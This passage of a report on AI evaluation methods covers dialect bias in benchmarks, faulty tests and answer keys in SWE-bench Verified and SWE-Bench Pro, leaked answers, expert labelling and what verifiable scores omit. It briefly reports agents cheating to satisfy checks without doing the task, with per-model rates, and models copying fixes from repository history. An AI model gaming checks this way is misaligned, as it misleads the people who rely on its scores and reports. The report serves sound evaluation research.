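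GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and about four fifths of that drop came from planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, its planning accuracy fell from 76% to 66%. An overall score can therefore depend heavily on one task and one prompt, so an evaluator should report each task separately.

Some of the gap may come from differences other than dialect. The AAVE versions sometimes contain typos and extra conversational phrases, while the Standard English versions are mostly the original text. To test whether unfamiliar text alone explained the gap, the researchers added random errors to the Standard English versions until they were at least as hard for models to predict as the AAVE ones. Two of the larger models still did worse on AAVE, so typos probably don't explain the whole gap, but the extra phrases could contribute.

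### The 2026 rerun

Elle corrected errors in the dataset and removed duplicates, leaving 1,200 pairs, then repeated the comparison with newer models. Eight models answered every problem with and without step-by-step reasoning. In all 16 cases they did worse in AAVE, by 1.5 to 5.7 points (3.4 on average).

GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model in the rerun, scored 91.1% in Standard English and 88.0% in AAVE when it reasoned before answering. It got about 37 more problems wrong in AAVE, an increase of about a third. Even if it had failed completely different problems in the two versions, which would make the comparison as noisy as possible, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

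The average gap is half the size that Lin and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that the problem has halved, because the models, instructions and some of the questions changed. There is little sign of progress among the strongest reasoning models, since GPT-5.5's gap of 3.1 points is slightly larger than o1's 2.6 two years earlier.

A checking rule can change what a test measures. A typical planning problem, for example, lists the steps of a fishing trip and which ones can happen at the same time, and the task is to find the shortest total time. If the answer is 80 minutes, the checking program also has to accept "80 min" and "1 hour 20 minutes". Elle required answers in seconds, so only 4,800 is correct.

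Matching became easier, but Elle acknowledges that the task became much harder, because models now have to convert units too. Without step-by-step reasoning, six of the eight models scored below 3% on planning in both dialects. A model that fails nearly every question can't show a gap between dialects, so these results make the overall difference look smaller. Questions for a group comparison should be hard enough that models make some mistakes but easy enough that they usually succeed.

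### Multiple-choice questions in six dialects

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) covers more varieties of English, including Appalachian, Indian and Singaporean English. Software applied grammatical rules to the questions in three multiple-choice benchmarks, for example turning "She is always studying" into "She always be studying", and left the answer options unchanged. Using software costs much less than hiring speakers, but Lin and colleagues found that rule-based AAVE usually lowered accuracy less than AAVE written by people.

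The study is best known for accuracy drops of up to 20%, but that figure covers only questions a model had already answered correctly in Standard English, so its score on them could not rise. The largest such drop was 21.6 points, for the small model Gemma 2B on MMLU, a broad exam, in Singaporean English. Gemma's accuracy on all of MMLU was 34.1% in both varieties because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost, as one would expect from a model that often guesses.

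On the full question sets, most drops were under 5 points. Mistral 7B had the largest drop on nearly identical sets of questions, from 85.4% to 79.8% on yes-or-no questions in Singaporean English. GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score fell by 2.8 points in the same variety. The evidence for a gap is good, but the gap is much smaller than 20%.

The full results can still help developers find the cause. Three grammatical features accounted for much of the drop in accuracy: "y'all", dropping "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "it" where Standard English has "there". In the American dialects, each alone explained 64% to 85% of the drop on the questions where it applied.

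### What a fair label leaves unmeasured

ReDial and the multiple-choice study measure whether a model gives each group correct answers, but not how it treats the people asking. Suppose a chatbot tells two users that John needs $100. It explains the calculation clearly to the user who writes in Standard English, but gives the one who writes in AAVE a curt reply with a remark about grammar. Both answers would be marked correct, so equal accuracy is not evidence of equal tone, clarity or respect. The evaluator would have to measure those separately, with people or a tested judge.

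### Extracting and matching the answer

Models usually surround an answer with explanation, so a program has to extract the answer before checking it. Many evaluations reintroduce a judge at this step by asking a model to read the whole response, style included, and decide whether the answer is right.

A strict format usually makes this unnecessary. LiveBench has models repeat the letter of a multiple-choice answer five times, because "EEEEE" is very unlikely to appear anywhere else in a response. For one maths competition, every answer must have three digits, so 25 becomes 025. Other tasks have models put the answer in tags or bold type.

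Matching can be harder than extraction. In one LiveBench problem, the key for an integral is

−sin(7) sin(8x) − cos(7) cos(8x) + tan(5x + 1).

A model might instead answer tan(5x + 1) − cos(8x − 7). The two expressions look different but are equal, which a program such as SymPy can confirm with algebra. Adding 3 to either would also give a correct integral, since the question allows any constant, but the program would have to compare derivatives to confirm that.

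Some answers will still defeat the rules. The evaluator can use a model for those and keep its task narrow:

1. Have a program extract the final answer and compare it with the key.
2. Send only unmatched answers to the model, with the question and the key but without the reasoning or any details about the writer.
3. Ask only whether the answer and the key mean the same thing, and allow "unclear" as a reply.
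4. Have a person check the unclear cases and a random sample of the rest.
5. Report how many answers the program couldn't extract, separately for each group.

If the program can't find a final answer, a model can copy it out word for word, and a program can check that the copied text appears in the response.

The fifth step matters because extraction failures can look like a difference in ability. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both dialects, but the program fails to extract 2% of its answers in Standard English and 6% in AAVE. If the program counts those answers as wrong, and they are as likely to be right as the rest, the scores will be 78.4% and 75.2%. That false gap of 3.2 points is as large as GPT-5.5's gap in the rerun.

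ReDial was open to this problem because its speakers also rewrote the format instructions. One AAVE version tells the model to "wrap that answer up" in tags. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes missed an AAVE instruction to give its function a particular name, and tests that call a function by name will fail even if the code is otherwise right. Identical format instructions in both versions would separate reasoning mistakes from format mistakes. If real users would write the whole request in dialect, a missed format instruction is also a real failure, but the evaluator should report it separately from wrong answers.

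## Errors in tests and answer keys

A program applies its tests or answer key consistently, but the tests or key can be wrong. They can fail correct work (a false rejection) or pass wrong work (a false acceptance). False rejections are easier to notice because developers look into the tasks their model fails and rarely reread the ones it passes.

### How checks go wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems based on real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Those tests came with the original fix, so they may reject other valid solutions.

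OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The task is to make its diagrams show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer created but the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails because the tests crash before checking its solution.

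Incomplete task descriptions also cause false rejections. In the maths library SymPy, one code change fixed three bugs, but the benchmark's task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

Sometimes the computer running the tests causes the errors. Epoch AI writes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example because a test needs internet access.

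False acceptances mostly come from tests that cover too little, like the HumanEval tests that would accept a function that compares only neighbouring numbers. A wrong answer key causes false rejections as well as false acceptances. If the key says 12 and the right answer is 15, the program fails everyone who solves the problem and passes anyone who makes the same mistake as the key's author.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

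Before releasing the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. Many of those 500 were still faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any faults the engineers found.

The audit found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49, checked for features the problems didn't mention in 26, and had miscellaneous faults in the other 7.

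The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which were the 27.6% of the benchmark that a strong model often failed. Tests that reject correct work are most likely to be in this group. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 / 500 = 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, and even this minimum is above the 5–10% that Epoch AI estimated earlier.

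Auditing only failures also hides false acceptances. If a problem's tests accepted wrong fixes, o3 would probably have passed consistently, and the problem would never have entered the audit. Deleting the 82 faulty problems would also help o3 more than other models, since o3's failures determined which problems the engineers reviewed. Auditing a random sample would avoid both difficulties.

If no model could pass the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which would have left little room to measure progress. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

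### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers, five per task, found 249.

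These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, and OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is the 16.4% minimum, not 59.4%. The SWE-Bench Pro figures may also be too low, because the deeper review didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared.

The engineers were better than the agents at spotting tests that cover too little, choosing this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or had overly narrow tests. OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to that range, when they exclude tasks whose tests covered too little, since those tasks are easier to pass.

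With errors in both directions, it's hard to know whether the top model's score of 80.3% is too high or too low. A model that failed every task with a strict test, missing requirement or misleading prompt could have scored at most about 77%, so the top model must have passed some of those tasks. It could have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it from training or found it in the project's files.

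### Leaked answers

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers in training, especially when they come from public code. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the corrected code when given only a task's identification number.

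GPT-5 could see the answers and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The test shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Leaks help models especially when tests require details that the task description omits. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. Some may have been lucky guesses, but a faulty test can clearly reward memory over skill.

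Answers can also leak through the test environment. The copy of a software project used in a test often includes its later history, which contains the fix a human wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from this history. The US standards agency NIST calls the use of such unintended information "solution contamination". Epoch AI prevents it on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue and blocking internet access.

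Keeping answers out of training data is harder. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and marking them with canary strings, which are unique text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. Its leak test found fewer and milder leaks on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. That benchmark still had a large share of broken tasks, so an evaluator has to check for leaks and faulty tests separately.

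Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results from 25 scenarios, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### When experts supply the answers

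Some questions have a factual answer that no program can work out, so evaluators ask experts to write the answer key. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for long research reports written by AI. Specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in reports on their own fields. They chose the reports they felt most confident about and knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

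The hidden tests were 143 claims with known answers. The researchers had added an error to 120 of them, such as a false citation or a reversed cause and effect. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The experts judged 60.8% of the claims correctly and got 56 wrong. At most 23 of those mistakes could have been on the confirmed claims, so the experts missed at least 33 of the 120 errors.

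The 39% error rate on the hidden claims may not hold for ordinary expert labels, because most of the hidden claims contained an error, while only 27% of the reports' other claims were unsupported. Experts who are better at confirming true claims than at catching false ones would do better on the ordinary material. Still, someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored about 84%, so the experts did badly at catching false claims, which is the most important part of the job.

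The researchers then used a method they call audit-then-score. An AI agent checks each claim independently and must present evidence where it disagrees with the current label. The expert compares this evidence with the existing explanation and decides whether to change the label. The agent receives a score only after that decision. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account by some of the same researchers, suggests that comparing two specific arguments is easier than assessing a claim from scratch.

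Most of the improvement came in the first round, when accuracy reached 80%. The published percentages imply the following counts for that round:

| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes, but none of the 16 where the agent was also wrong. This suggests that the agent's evidence helped them, and that they would have corrected few mistakes by simply looking again. The agent misled them on 4 claims, which is 2.8% of all the claims but 17% of those where it argued against a correct label.

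The audits took less expert time than the original labelling. The whole project took more than 400 expert hours, and the three audit rounds took about a third of the experts' time on the test set. Auditing a random 75% of the disagreements would have given almost the same final accuracy, 89.5%.

Auditing only disagreements misses mistakes shared by the expert and the agent, and it inflates the agent's estimated accuracy. When the researchers audited disagreements on an older benchmark, SciFact, their agent's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Some of SciFact's labels were evidently faulty or ambiguous, but this kind of audit could only have raised the score, because nobody looked for cases where the agent had agreed with a wrong label.

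### Labels that are unfair to a group

A program that compares text with a key can reject answers that are right but written differently. Like extraction failures, this creates a false gap between groups if it happens more often for one of them. For example, German speakers usually write 3.5 as "3,5", which a program that recognises only the decimal point would mark wrong.

Accepting both number formats solves most of the problem, but "1,234" is more than a thousand in English and just over one in German, so the program also has to apply the right convention. Names cause similar trouble when they have several accepted spellings in the Latin alphabet. The evaluator should collect real answers from each group before finalising the list of accepted forms.

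Recorded outcomes can be unfair even when every record is accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), published in Science, examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. But less money was spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

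The researchers found the problem by taking patients who had the same score and comparing their signs of uncontrolled illness, a more direct measure of need. Checking the costs against hospital bills would not have revealed it, because the costs could all be correct.

A verifiable label could also measure the wrong thing in an evaluation of an AI judge that screens job applications. If the label is whether an employer hired each person, it records what the employer did rather than who was qualified. Suppose two groups each include 100 qualified applicants, and the employer hired 80 from one group and 50 from the other. A judge that correctly recommended all 200 would be marked wrong on 20 people from the first group and 50 from the second, while one that copied the employer's decisions would get a perfect score.

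### Auditing a set of labels

An evaluator can estimate both kinds of error with a sample of work that the check has already graded:

1. Draw random samples of passes and failures, separately for each group of writers or users.
2. Have at least three qualified people assess each item independently, without seeing the check's verdict or the writer's group.
3. Mix in some items with known answers, to measure how accurate the reviewers are.
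4. Settle disagreements by comparing evidence, and record the cause of each error.
5. Calculate the false rejection and false acceptance rates for each group.
6. Correct or remove faulty items, then rescore every model on the same revised set.

For code, the reviewers should read the task description and decide what it requires before they see the tests. Otherwise, a requirement that appears only in the tests may seem obvious. AI agents can help find possible faults, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro, but people should also review a random sample of the items the agents don't flag.

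Suppose each of two groups submits 5,000 answers, and the reviewers examine 100 passes and 100 failures from each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the check | 3,200 (64%) | 2,800 (56%) |
| Failed by the check | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Sampled passes that were wrong | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Sampled failures that were correct | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Estimated correct answers | 3,220 (64.4%) | 3,100 (62.0%) |
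| False rejection rate | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| False acceptance rate | 9.0% | 7.4% |

In group A, an estimated 10% of the 1,800 failures are correct (180 answers) and 5% of the 3,200 passes are wrong (160 answers), so there are 3,200 − 160 + 180 = 3,220 correct answers. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the check failed, 180 / 3,220 = 5.6%. The 10% in the sample is the share of failures that were mistaken, which would change if the answers got better or worse, even if the check stayed the same.

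The check puts group B 8 points behind, but after the audit the estimated gap is 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points for samples of this size. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that faulty checks created some of the gap, but it can't show whether any real difference remains.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers are right. If they share a prejudice, or if the outcome they check is a poor proxy for the construct, both error rates can be low even though the label is unfair. The evaluator should also compare the label with a more direct measure of the construct, as the health care researchers did.

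In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is especially useful to someone choosing between two models. If their order changes when the faulty tasks are removed, the original ranking depended on errors in the benchmark.

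## What a verifiable score leaves out

An answer key or a set of tests can be error-free and still miss much of what the evaluator wants to know. A program that checks whether an essay has at least 500 words is always right, but passing that check is very weak evidence that the essay is good.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the trait or ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from evidence such as survey answers. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care about whether a model can do mathematics rather than how it does on any particular maths benchmark, because its mathematical ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

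A score can be invalid because it counts something it isn't meant to measure, as when a model that knows the answer loses marks for its formatting. Verifiable scores are more often invalid because the check, though correct, covers only part of what it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this a lack of content validity. If a maths tutor should give right answers that students can follow, a key that checks only the final number doesn't test whether students can follow the answer.

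The omission does little harm if the scored and unscored halves are correlated. A tutor that gets more answers right may also explain them better, in which case the answer key would still rank tutors correctly. But an evaluator can't assume this without measuring the unscored half at least once.

### How common the problem is

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading AI conferences. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching against an answer key for at least some of their scores, and 40.7% used it for all of them. Only 17.1% used a model judge. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

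Many benchmarks also leave unclear what they measure. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that they were valid measures, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

These figures don't show how many benchmarks are invalid. Exact matching is fine when a benchmark measures a narrow ability. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but it is a mistake to treat a high score on it as proof of general logical reasoning. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52).

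The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define the construct, keep other skills out of the score, choose representative questions, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for leaks, use statistics, analyse the errors models make, and justify the benchmark's validity. Defining the construct and choosing representative questions matter most for partial coverage. A definition should list the aspects the benchmark excludes, and each component of a broad skill should have its own score. Representative questions matter because existing exams were written for people. A no-calculator exam, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

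### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

The best measurement of what tests leave out is a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked four people who maintain three of the benchmark's open-source projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. Without knowing who had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it into the project or ask for changes.

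Such decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divides the merge rate for AI patches by 0.68:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted merge rate is 50%. On average, the models' test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rate, or 34.9 points higher without the adjustment.

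The two gaps together imply that maintainers would merge about four in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten of the human patches. After the adjustment, a little over 40% of the test-passing AI patches would still be rejected, a share METR describes as roughly half.

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two problems, so they wrongly accepted those patches. Of the three, only code quality is something the tests were never designed to measure.

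Models with similar test scores can differ in code quality. On the 95 issues in the study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more issues than the earlier Claude Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark's score doesn't measure.

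The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 human patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look too large.

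METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This probably widens the gap a little because some of the benchmark's tests are too strict, although maintainers found valid patches on only one of the 27 issues they checked for this. METR told the maintainers not to require new tests, which narrows the gap by making the AI patches easier to accept.

The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and its newest model is from 2025. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would normally have. Merge rates may have risen more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only the leading models.

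METR argues that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It explicitly doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, or that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, since better prompts might fix many of the problems. It also doesn't claim to have compared AI with humans on equal terms, because the models had one attempt while human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

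An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, examined the problems in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation or formatting problems. Fixing each would have taken an estimated 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks took human developers an average of 1.3 hours.

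These problems were about as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Only four patches passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that test results were a poor guide to whether a patch met the projects' other requirements.

### Scoring whether code is good enough to merge

Newer benchmarks are designed to measure directly what a verifiable score leaves out. In June 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode, which scores a patch on whether a maintainer would merge it. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

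Programs do much of the grading. They run tests, apply the project's style checks and confirm that the patch changes only the files it should. They also run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where a useful test ought to fail. For qualities that are harder to check, such as readability, a language model scores the patch against the maintainer's written criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion gets zero.

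One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so the patch would have passed a test of the output. But if someone later changed where the new function sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this an essential criterion, so the patch failed.

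Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more essential criteria than version 1.1. Some cover work that isn't in the instructions but that a careful developer would do, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Among the eight models Cognition compared, the spread in scores grew from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The new tasks are also larger and come from more projects, so the stricter criteria may not explain all of these changes.

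Measuring more means using a model judge again, and that judge needs the same tests as any other. Cognition also said in June that it had no plans to release the tasks. Keeping them private protects them from leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to audit the criteria.

### Programs, written criteria and learned preferences

Even a good rubric contains only what someone has managed to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much that leaves out. They assembled records of 42 kinds of real human choice, such as which code changes maintainers merged, which papers a conference accepted and which stories Reddit users upvoted. They then predicted the choices in three ways:

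1. Programs measured features of each text, such as whether a code change made failing tests pass.
2. A language model also scored each text on written criteria, such as whether every step of a proof follows from the last.
3. A model trained on past choices read the text itself, in most cases along with the scores from the first two methods.

The verifiability gap is the improvement from the first method to the second, and it measures what people can describe but a program can't check. The articulability gap is the improvement from the second method to the third, and it measures what a model can learn from people's choices but the written criteria don't capture.

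They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked the texts people chose above the others. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that a method captures is

share = (AUC of the method − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5).

For story upvotes, the AUC was 0.609 with programs, 0.665 with written criteria added and 0.792 with the trained model. Programs therefore captured 0.109 / 0.292 = 37% of the predictable preference. The published figures give the following shares for four kinds of choice:

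| Choice | Programs | Added by written criteria | Added by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer to a programming question (bounty) | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Best answer to a maths question (bounty) | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Papers accepted at ICLR | 61% together with criteria | | 39% |
| Stories with many upvotes | 37% | 19% | 43% |

Averaged over several kinds of choice, the articulability gap was 14% in code, 12% in maths, and 39% in both peer review and fiction. Within a field, the gap varied a lot between kinds of choice. In code, it was 28% for whether maintainers merged a change, the same kind of decision that METR studied. In maths, it was 5% for competition solutions and 26% for votes on forum answers.

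Verifiability also varied within maths. People who ask maths questions evidently want more than a correct formula. Programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at most, while written criteria reached about 0.65.

A large articulability gap could just mean that the written criteria were bad. Spangher and colleagues tested this by generating more criteria until new ones stopped helping. On the stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that adding more would never raise it above 0.668. Combining the scores of seven judge models added at most 0.005 on the two tasks where they tried it.

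The evidence on peer review is less settled. Better prompts could raise the AUC of the written criteria by up to 0.05, which would cut the gap for ICLR acceptance from 39% to about 21%. Both methods also used only the papers' abstracts and basic details. No expert wrote a rubric for any of the 42 tasks, so a good reviewer's own criteria might capture more than the automatically collected ones.

The trained model is also an incomplete measure of preference. Using half of a paper's human reviewers to predict ICLR's decision gave an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the model. The gaps therefore reflect what one kind of model can learn from the text, and they could grow with a better model or more data.

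Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. They ruled out several other explanations but didn't directly establish what the trained model had learned. For most tasks, they also can't distinguish a shared but unstated preference from differences between individual raters.

Two people read texts that scored highly with the trained model but not on the criteria. They most often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name, but the readers often struggled to describe them further.

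### Taste, popularity or bias

A model trained on people's choices learns whatever predicts them. Stories may get upvotes because of when someone posted them, and papers may get citations because their topic is fashionable. If so, part of the articulability gap has nothing to do with quality.

Spangher and colleagues looked for such features and tried to remove their influence. On story upvotes, this lowered the trained model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74, and they estimated that it would level off at 0.73 if the search continued. If the AUC of the written criteria stayed at 0.665, the articulability gap would then be 28% instead of 43%.

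In another experiment, they gave the written-criteria method information about how well similar texts had done, but no new criteria. This closed 46% of the gap for citations, which suggests that much of what the trained model had learned about citations was which topics get cited. The same information closed only 7% of the gap for ICLR acceptance and 12% for story upvotes, so topic popularity explains little of the gap in those two cases.

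The fiction figure needs particular caution because both tasks in the 39% average measure popularity, one by upvotes and the other by followers. On a list of the year's best very short stories chosen by editors, the trained model did no better than the written criteria. More generally, gaps were largest for community votes and smallest for selections by experts. Spangher and colleagues suggest that this is because large groups share norms that are hard to state. But people may also notice and upvote what is already popular, which would produce the same pattern.

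The trained model did predict people's choices better than the written criteria. When the two picked different papers, the trained model matched people's choice 2.1 times as often as the criteria did for ICLR acceptance, and 4.4 times as often for citations. This is good evidence that the criteria miss something that influences people, but it isn't evidence that what they miss is always worth rewarding.

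The same limit applies to bias against groups. If voters mark down stories in a dialect, a model trained on their votes will learn to do the same. Removing the effects of length, topic or posting time won't fix this, and a language model asked to identify irrelevant features might treat dialect as part of a story's quality. A written criterion at least lets people see and dispute what it rewards. Matched pairs can test the trained model for a dialect penalty, but they can't show what else it has learned.

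### Optimising for what can be checked

A partial score does more damage when developers use it to train or select models. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. If longer, more defensive code passes more tests but is harder to maintain, training on test results will make the model's code less maintainable, even if every test is correct. If test results and maintainability are unrelated, training will leave maintainability roughly unchanged.

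Spangher and colleagues tested a mild version of this. For each prompt, such as the opening idea for a story, they collected 18 responses from three models and added human-written ones. On average, the response that the trained model ranked highest was around the 70th percentile on the written criteria, while the response that scored highest on the criteria reached only the 60th percentile in the trained model's ranking.

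For one story prompt about a necromancer, the criteria selected a scene between a master and an apprentice that had full marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The trained model selected a first-person account with the opposite scores. Across more than 7,000 generated stories, the criteria similarly favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

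Spangher and colleagues conclude that stressing written criteria loses the unwritten part of people's preferences. The experiment supports a weaker version of that claim. A random pick would rank at the 50th percentile, so choosing by the criteria still did slightly better than chance, even when scored by the trained model. Some of the asymmetry is built in, because the trained model can take the criteria into account but the criteria can't reflect what only the trained model has learned. No people rated the responses, and nobody trained a model on either score.

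Training optimises a score far harder than choosing the best of about 20 responses does, so the effect could be larger in practice. Spangher and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that optimising an incomplete measure can leave people worse off than not optimising at all.

METR's results are more reassuring, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's code quality improved over Opus 4's while its test results barely changed. This shows that models can improve on qualities that tests don't measure. In its 2025 study, METR suggested that much depends on whether model judges can usefully reward those qualities in training.

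### Consequences for fairness

A benchmark that scores only what a program can check, such as the dialect benchmark ReDial, keeps a judge's bias out of the score. But it can also hide differences in how clearly a model explains its answers to two groups, and those differences can be larger than the judge's bias.

Suppose an AI tutor gives the right answer to 85% of questions from each of two groups. Students in group A can follow 80% of its correct explanations, but students in group B can follow only 60%, perhaps because the tutor replies more briefly to questions in their dialect. The share of questions with an answer that is both right and understandable is

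group A: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

group B: 0.85 × 0.60 = 51%.

The answer key shows no gap between the groups, although the real gap is 17 points. Suppose a model judge scores the whole response, and its bias lowers group B's result by 5 points. The judge would show a gap of 22 points, which is much closer to the truth than the key's result, even though the judge is biased and the key isn't.

If the explanations had been equally clear, the key would have been right and the judge would have reported a false gap of 5 points. A comparison using only the key is therefore more accurate only when the judge's bias is larger than the difference the key leaves out. An evaluator can estimate the bias with matched pairs, but can't detect the difference from the key's results, even by adding more questions.

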